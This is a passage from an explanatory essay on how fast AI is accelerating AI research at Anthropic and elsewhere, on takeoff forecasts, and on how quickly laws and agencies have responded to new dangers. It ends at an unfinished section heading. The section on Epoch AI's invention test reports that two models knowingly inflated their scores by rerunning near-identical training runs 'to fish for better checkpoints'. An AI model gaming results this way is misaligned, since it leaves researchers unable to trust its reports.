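Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading AI models, worked inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. In other tests that year, AI was still poor at inventing new methods on its own.

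### Inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at METR spent eleven weeks on the estimate. They held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

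The main estimate comes from METR, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in nearly two. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in an unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report had already implied a ratio of 1.97.

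The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of the measured acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, in which case the higher ratio is the better guide.

The estimate also depends on internal models that the public cannot use. Including them makes it hard to argue that the trend stayed the same apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone could argue this from released models alone.

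Scores that Anthropic released a month later point the same way. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows Claude models rising from 130 to 140.5 on Anthropic's index between June 2024 and February 2025, and unreleased models rising from 175.8 to 186.3 between August and November 2026. Both gains were 10.5 points, but the first took eight months and the second took three. This is only a rough check, because two short spans picked from a long record can exaggerate a trend, and a one-point gain at 180 may not represent the same improvement as one at 130.

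METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now twice as fast as before, this implies that it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

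Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this material could speed up other developers. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

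The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most for estimating how long a takeoff would last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Economists have argued for years about whether a shortage of computers would hold back AI researchers. METR may have seen some of the best data on the question, but outsiders cannot use it.

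Tests are also reaching the limits of what they can measure. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, which can hide further progress. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the calculation gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR declined to treat any of its figures for that model as robust.

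### How much faster the researchers work

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Cotra began with two sources of better models, larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If each source used to supply half the progress, for example, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra used a range of two to three times for the speedup in algorithms.

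Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it takes still more labour. Cotra's rough overall estimate was that AI was letting Anthropic's researchers do about ten days' work each day.

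The answer depends heavily on labour's assumed share of the result. If that share were two-thirds instead of half, the range of four to nine would become about three to five. If it were one-third, as Ho and Whitfill guessed from spending, the range would become eight to twenty-seven.

Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to her figure, but such reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

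Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed. AI may write longer code for the same job, and coding is only part of research.

OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, a figure Mowshowitz quotes in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. The company warned that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

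Cotra's most alarming conclusion was that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires the acceleration to compound, with each improvement in AI making the next come sooner. A single measured doubling of the pace of progress fits both compounding and a one-off jump. After a one-off doubling, progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take five. It would take two and a half years if the pace were twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third.

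The result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about the next doubling, including forecasts that it won't happen.

### Tests of invention

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether AI could make a discovery of its own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Its researchers chose a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the technique to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI) and no internet access.

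GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's figure is corrected for its method making training much slower. A more generous figure, without that correction, is 35%. Sol also seems to have got its improvement by copying older methods.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The transcripts show that both recognised what they were doing, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers at a company that used such an agent would have to spend some of their time checking its claims.

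Newer models that had probably learned the technique from their training data did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it from memory, while Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. So models still had trouble implementing a known idea, as well as coming up with a new one. The test covers only one technique, and another might have given quite different numbers. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

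Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

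The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. Yet the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents struggled when those hypotheses were challenged. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on one method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it repeated one of the tasks, but it overspent early instead.

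The sample was very small, at only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them, and had answered the same questions using their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely. Still, the flaws were basic enough that a more sympathetic grader would probably have rejected the papers too.

### Why fast progress and weak invention can both be true

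Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks of a ten-week project deciding what to try and judging the results, and the other eight coding, running and fixing experiments. If AI cuts those eight weeks to half a week, the project takes two and a half weeks, and the researcher works four times as fast without AI having invented anything.

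The same arithmetic gives some reason to doubt Cotra's estimate. If a researcher works ten times as fast, a project that used to take ten weeks now takes one, so the part that AI cannot shorten must take no more than a week. Either researchers spent very little time on judgement before, or AI now helps with that too, or ten is too high.

The measurements also cover different abilities. METR's ratio describes progress on well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a grader can easily check. Developers can train a model directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, but nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a research direction is worth a month's work.

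Even for ordinary office work, Epoch AI's index only roughly predicts how well a model will do. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Fable scored 17 points higher on the real work. None of the six recent models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of models. Kirgis and colleagues used a publicly available model, while Anthropic's staff work with stronger internal ones. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score in Epoch's test. But that can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-6 Astra had the answer to Epoch's problem and still did not match it.

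Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If companies can improve their models mostly by tuning things they can measure, AI's weakness at invention will hardly slow the feedback loop. If large gains need rare new ideas, the loop will stall whenever AI has used up the ideas people supply. METR's ratio is some evidence for the first possibility, at least over a single year.

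### Algorithms and computing power

A software-driven takeoff could start without new chip factories, so it matters how much recent progress came from algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train one year would take 10²⁵ the next. Efficiency would double every 4.6 months, almost exactly the starting pace that Chan and colleagues assumed for their timetable.

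Some of that gain depends on large computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes figures from another paper, in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient in one of 10¹⁷. The extrapolated figure is 91 at the scale of 2017, when its inventors published the transformer. If training runs had stopped growing at 10¹⁵ operations, researchers would not have measured most of that advance.

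Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number of operations. Kaplan thought a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶.

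This is weaker support for a software-only takeoff than it may seem. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A small final training run can follow a great deal of other computing, so we can't infer from his statement how fast the algorithms would have improved with a fixed stock of chips.

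Kaplan's article also shows how much the apparent pace of progress depends on the measure. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904. Their scores on Anthropic's capability index, however, rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149. By contrast, according to METR, OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast as before since the start of 2026, without a comparable acceleration in capability scores.

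### Two forecasts

The new measurements have already changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. The main new evidence in the update was an estimate that AI was speeding up one company's research. Before the update, even the author who expected the quickest progress saw only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors think such AI will likely arrive in 2027.

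*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, gives dates at least twenty years later. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions were unusually accurate.

| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
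| Time of forecast | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Assumption | No substantial deliberate slowdown | The milestone comes this century |
| Answer | Likely in 2027 | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 |

Most of the difference could come from the forecasters answering different questions. An AI might replace the best AI researchers and still lose to good professionals in some occupation where training data is scarce. The institute's milestone covers every occupation, so its date depends on the last one where AI falls short. The AI Futures authors also leave aside deliberate slowdowns, which the institute's panel could take into account. The panel answered half a year before METR published its assessment, and some panelists might have changed their minds since. However, the panel's dates assume that the milestone comes this century, which makes them earlier than they would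 otherwise be.

In a second forecast, closer to the institute's, the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The disagreement is therefore about timing as well as wording, because few people who expected the median dates of 2047 or 2050 would put the chance that high.

Neither milestone is superintelligence, so neither date gives the length of a takeoff. But AI Futures does give some indication of it, because it expects AI to replace the best researchers in 2027 and thinks AI may well surpass top experts at nearly everything by the end of that year. In that case society would have months between the two, which is close to what Voss predicted in 2006. The panel forecast only one milestone, so its dates don't indicate how long a takeoff would last.

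### The three positions of 2003

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to speed up suddenly, possibly within hours. By late 2026, AI had been contributing heavily to AI research for about a year, and the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but there had been no takeoff in hours or days. This counts against the idea that a takeoff must begin as soon as AI can help with its own code. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expected a long period of slow work before the breakthrough and admitted he was guessing where the first bottleneck would be.

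Hibbard expected technical problems to keep the transition slow. So far, they have not stopped progress from speeding up as models became more capable, though he may still be right about the stage after human-level AI.

The present looks most like Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff. People choose the research questions, companies pay for the computers, and AI speeds up each round of work. But this resemblance is weak evidence for his timescale of a few years, because he counts from the point when an AI is slightly below human level in every area. An AI system doing research that settles on one idea after five hours and then adds caveats may not have reached that point.

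The three men disagreed mainly about what would happen above human level, and nobody has yet measured AI research at that level. METR's ratio comes from teams in which people still make the most important contributions. Once AI makes those contributions, the pace of research could jump because researchers' judgement no longer limits it, or it could level off because it is limited by experiments and computers.

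## How long laws and institutions take to respond

Forecasts of AI progress cover only how long people would have to act. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly legal, political and social institutions respond. Premise 3 is that they act slowly, but the debaters of 2003 gave hardly any dates to support or refute it. Past cases give some idea of their speed, with governments taking anywhere from two weeks to a quarter of a century to respond to new dangers.

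### The parts of response time

A response has four parts: recognition, agreement, enactment and enforcement. The response time R is often shorter than the sum of their durations because the parts can overlap. For example, an agency can hire inspectors while legislators are still arguing.

Recognition takes time even after the public is alarmed. People can be frightened of AI in general while officials still don't know which model did what, because the company that built it has most of the facts. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post. Lawmakers can shorten this delay by requiring companies to report incidents. California gives developers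 fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours.

Checking evidence can take longer than finding it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of its models took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. They were not cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker. But if AI produces evidence faster than people can check it, recognizing a problem will take up a growing share of the time needed to respond.

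The time needed to reach agreement depends on how far apart the people involved are. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, exactly a year later. An emergency probably shortens this stage more than any other, because opponents fear that voters will blame them for a delay.

Procedures set a minimum time for enacting a law. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) dates the political agreement on the AI Act to December 2023 and its entry into force to 1 August 2024. Final votes, legal checks, and translation into the EU's 24 official languages took up the eight months in between. Legislators can hurry such steps once they agree. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, the Council of the EU announced a deal the day before the Committee of the Regions, an advisory body, delivered its opinion.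 The Council's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dates that opinion to 7 May.

People often leave out enforcement when they say how long a law took. Officials have to write technical standards, hire staff who understand the technology, give companies time to comply, investigate those that don't and win in court. Legislators can save time by using an existing agency or cutting the grace period, but they can't do much to speed up inspectors' training.

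### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The parts also affect each other, for a reason David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set out in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control has become "costly and slow", as *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that new technologies keep changing form, and their effects become clear only as people use them widely and build social and economic life around them.

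If officials wait for better evidence, they may find it easier to agree on a measure but harder to enforce it. Switching off an AI causes almost no disruption while a few hundred people are testing it, but would itself do harm once banks and hospitals rely on it.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and he recommended technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be mistakes. This advice gets less attention than the dilemma itself. Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his ideas in depth.

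*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the dilemma is not really a dilemma. One reason to agree is that knowledge and control both change by degrees, so most technologies have a middle period, often lasting decades, when people know a fair amount about the harms and can still do something about them. In a three-year takeoff this period might last a few months, and in a takeoff of hours it would hardly exist.

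Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the related complaint that technology moves faster than law. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, helped popularise the term around 2011. On this view, technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, getting slower, so some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog on technology policy, adds that people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, while government has become more dysfunctional and less able to adapt.

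AI has already changed while legislators were writing a law to regulate it. The European Commission's original proposal for the EU's AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position six days later, according to Digital Policy Alert. Legislators then had to work out most of the rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT in the last year of negotiations.

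SB 53 may have become outdated even faster. Its duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, the law's first year in force, fell below that threshold, including some at the frontier. A state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

Some scholars object to the idea that law and technology are in a race. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has argued that law needs to change only where a new technology creates a problem that existing rules handle badly. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Lawmaking is also slow partly by design, since second chambers, public comment and judicial review exist to catch bad laws. These are good points about ordinary harms, but they are less reassuring about a takeoff,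 because few existing laws let anyone stop a company from using AI to improve AI inside its own data centres.

### Ten timings

The table measures each response from a shock or a formal proposal to the date when the measure took effect or will do so.

| Measure | Clock starts | Enacted | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act (US) | Covid-19 emergency declared, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 days |
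| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 days |
| EU law delaying parts of the AI Act | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
| SB 53 (California) | Bill introduced, 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| Atomic Energy Act (US) | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 1 August 1946 | New commission takes over, 1 January 1947 | 17 months |
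| RAISE Act (New York) | Bill introduced, 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | Enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside products | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
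| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Opened for signature, 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 24 years 7 months |

The longest response took more than 600 times as long as the shortest, but the times are not all measured from the same stage. Some are measured from a shock, which comes before recognition, and others from a formal proposal, which comes after much of the recognition and some of the agreement. The European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI fourteen months before it proposed the AI Act, so the EU's figures are too short by at least that much.

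### Ordinary speed

European legislators took over three years to pass the AI Act and then eight months to postpone part of it. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, a postponement came into force that delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months. It was part of what the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. According to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, legislators had treated the new dates with "utmost priority".

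The EU needed the delay because preparations for enforcement were late. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national frameworks. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

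Legislators can also move quickly when they tighten rules. The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendments. Agreement was probably much easier because the ban is narrow and the harm was already familiar.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models matter most for a takeoff, because they cover the most capable AI. The rules have applied to companies since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with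 a 36-person team*).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was five years and four months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. If AI capability doubled every six months, it would have grown more than 1,000-fold in that time. A request for information is only the start of enforcement, and a contested fine could take years more.

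American states moved faster but required less of developers. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. It took effect a year after it was introduced, or almost two years after the introduction of an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The New York Law Journal (2025) describes SB 53 as the model for New York's final law.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It had been introduced three months earlier, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).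 Technology companies also lobbied hard against it. Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls the amended law narrower and less punitive, and the largest fine fell from $30 million to $3 million.

Hochul signed the narrower text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, whereas the June version would have taken effect ninety days after she signed it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law could still face a federal challenge after it takes effect. Eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

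### Emergency speed

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks. It could move this fast partly because the Justice Department had already asked for many of these powers before then. The House of Representatives voted on the final bill the day after its introduction, leaving members little time to read it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had gone beyond the Act by collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress had at least followed something like Collingridge's advice, by setting some of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them.

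The CARES Act of March 2020 committed about $2.2 trillion to pandemic relief two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The first payments reached households in April. Congress's auditors later found that about $1.4 billion had gone to dead people. That loss was small compared with the benefit of acting quickly, since the payments kept millions of households solvent, but mistakes in an AI law might be harder to correct than misdirected payments.

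Both laws gave money or powers mainly to existing agencies. AI regulation would require setting up control over a private industry that few officials understand, which neither law did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a closer comparison. Hiroshima was an unusually clear warning, yet Congress took almost a year to pass the Act, largely because of a dispute over military or civilian control. The new civilian commission assumed control five months later.

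Even that was an easy case in one respect, because the government already owned the bomb factories and had no companies to bargain with. In the Act, Congress also made the serious mistake of cutting off nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Most members did not know that the two governments had secretly agreed to continue cooperating.

### International speed

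The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty accepted those five as nuclear powers and tried to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, so it came too late to achieve the aim of the 1946 plan.

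Governments sometimes agree much faster. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, and it came into force that October. But their governments had been discussing a test ban for about five years, and they agreed by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to verify. A treaty on AI would be even harder to verify, since training a model doesn't cause an explosion that other countries can detect.

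### Routes that need no new law

Officials who already have the power to act don't have to wait for a law to be agreed and passed. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. About 4,500 aircraft landed, nearly all within three hours. Air traffic controllers could already see the planes and talk to the pilots, who were used to obeying them, whereas no government has a comparable system for AI data centres.

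The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry, so it did not have to wait for an AI law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about safety, but its power to stop a company from training a dangerous model is much less clear if the company has described the model honestly.

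Export controls are another existing power. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect four days later (BIS 2026). It requires licences for chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. BIS used a procedure that lets a rule take effect before public comment, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

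Those four days cover only the last step. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, but for another four years Chinese companies could get round the restrictions by renting chips abroad. A law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls the rule "long-awaited". Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have ninety days to get a licence. Haste has left legal doubts, since Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about earlier data centre deals contestable.

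Agencies can abandon rules as easily as they issue them. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026. During the eighteen months in between, companies were unsure which parts still applied.

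Private experts can sometimes act faster than any agency. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to stay secure against quantum computers, was a candidate for a new US standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) moved it to the third round of its competition on 14 May 2026, after eighteen months of evaluation (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*, 2026). On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours of work with one researcher. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), they confirmed the attack worked and said the obvious repairs, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

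The designers had more than a day to respond, because Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, at least four weeks before they withdrew HAWK. That was still quick, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Anthropic's code could break a small version of HAWK in under four hours on one large server, so the attack was hard to dispute. The designers could withdraw the scheme themselves, and nobody was using it.

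Replacing cryptography already in use takes far longer. In a message to NIST's forum, *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, Mattsson (2026) expected no final standards from this competition until around 2030. He thought that would be too late for some long-lived devices, which need to stop using vulnerable methods by 2035. Collingridge's dilemma fits both cases, because the designers could drop an unused scheme overnight, while users of the older methods need more than a decade. A company that discovered a danger in its most profitable AI model would be in a position closer to the users'.

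### Which responses fit which takeoffs

In a takeoff lasting hours or days, only people who already had the authority and the means to shut an AI down could respond. With a few months to act, agencies could also use their existing powers, and a frightened legislature could pass an emergency law. Judging by the emergency laws of 2001 and 2020, it would mostly give money and powers to existing agencies.

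The hypothetical three-year takeoff had a window of eighteen months. A law that took as long as SB 53 would be in force six months before the window closed, one that took as long as the RAISE Act would be four months late, and rules that took as long as the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would be almost four years late. But a law like SB 53 might not help much even if it came in time, because it only lets California fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and the state cannot use it to stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

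Legislators passed the recent AI laws when concern was fairly mild, so they would probably move faster in a real emergency. The Atomic Energy Act suggests there are limits to how much faster. A reasonable guess is that a country would need one to two years after a general alarm to pass a law restricting AI companies and start enforcing it. That guess is based on very few cases, and a government willing to seize data centres first and settle the law later could act much faster.

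Premise 3 therefore holds for only some responses. Yudkowsky's side was right about treaties and comprehensive regulation, both of which Hibbard's plan called for. If Hibbard was right that society would have decades, a national licensing law would still come in time, though his treaties might not.

A slow law can also be ready in time if legislators begin early. Suppose that general alarm about AI came in January 2027. By then, more than five and a half years would have passed since the European Commission proposed the AI Act, longer than the Act's rules for general-purpose models took to become enforceable. The head start H would already exceed the response time R in the inequality W + H < R, so the Commission could use its powers on the first day of the alarm. But it would have very few inspectors. The rules were also written mainly for models that companies sell, and the greatest danger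 might come from a model still used only inside a company's laboratory.

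## Whether people would notice in time

The window for action opens when people generally recognise that AI has become dangerous, so its length depends on when they notice as well as on the AI. If people can act until the takeoff is over, a ten-year takeoff that nobody notices for nine and a half years leaves them six months, while a six-month takeoff leaves them two and a half years if they recognise the danger two years before the takeoff starts.

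### Leaks, press releases and experts

Hibbard relied on whistle-blowers to expose the first intelligent machines, because in an open society "exciting news has a way of getting out". But outsiders also have to understand what has leaked, and news of a very capable program may sound like any other announcement from a technology company.

Yudkowsky thought AGI would surprise the world, a view Luke Muehlhauser quoted and answered in *Will AGI surprise the world?* (2014). Yudkowsky distrusted any forecast in which some event makes everyone see the truth and agree on a policy. He expected the public to see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* People who already talked about robot overlords would keep doing so, and fears about jobs would reinforce whatever each person already believed about inequality.

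Muehlhauser expected officials and research funders to respond once prestigious AI scientists said publicly that AI was plausibly two to six decades away. He based this on the responses to ozone-destroying chemicals in the late 1970s and to global warming in the late 1980s. He thought awareness would spread more slowly for AGI because it is harder to forecast. He also thought leaders would know it was coming but fail to coordinate well enough. His climate example supports the prediction about coordination, since emissions kept rising for decades after governments began to respond. He also saw a worrying chance that AGI would come "out of nowhere", as when someone suddenly proves a theorem after decades of failed attempts.

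One reader replied that intellectuals would easily distinguish Watson from AI that disrupts the economy, so the world would be surprised only if AI improved in a sudden jump. Another expected machines with bodies, such as fleets of drones, to cause a scare, because a smarter "talking box" would look harmless. A third thought it might take an accident like Chernobyl to alarm people.

### The fire alarm

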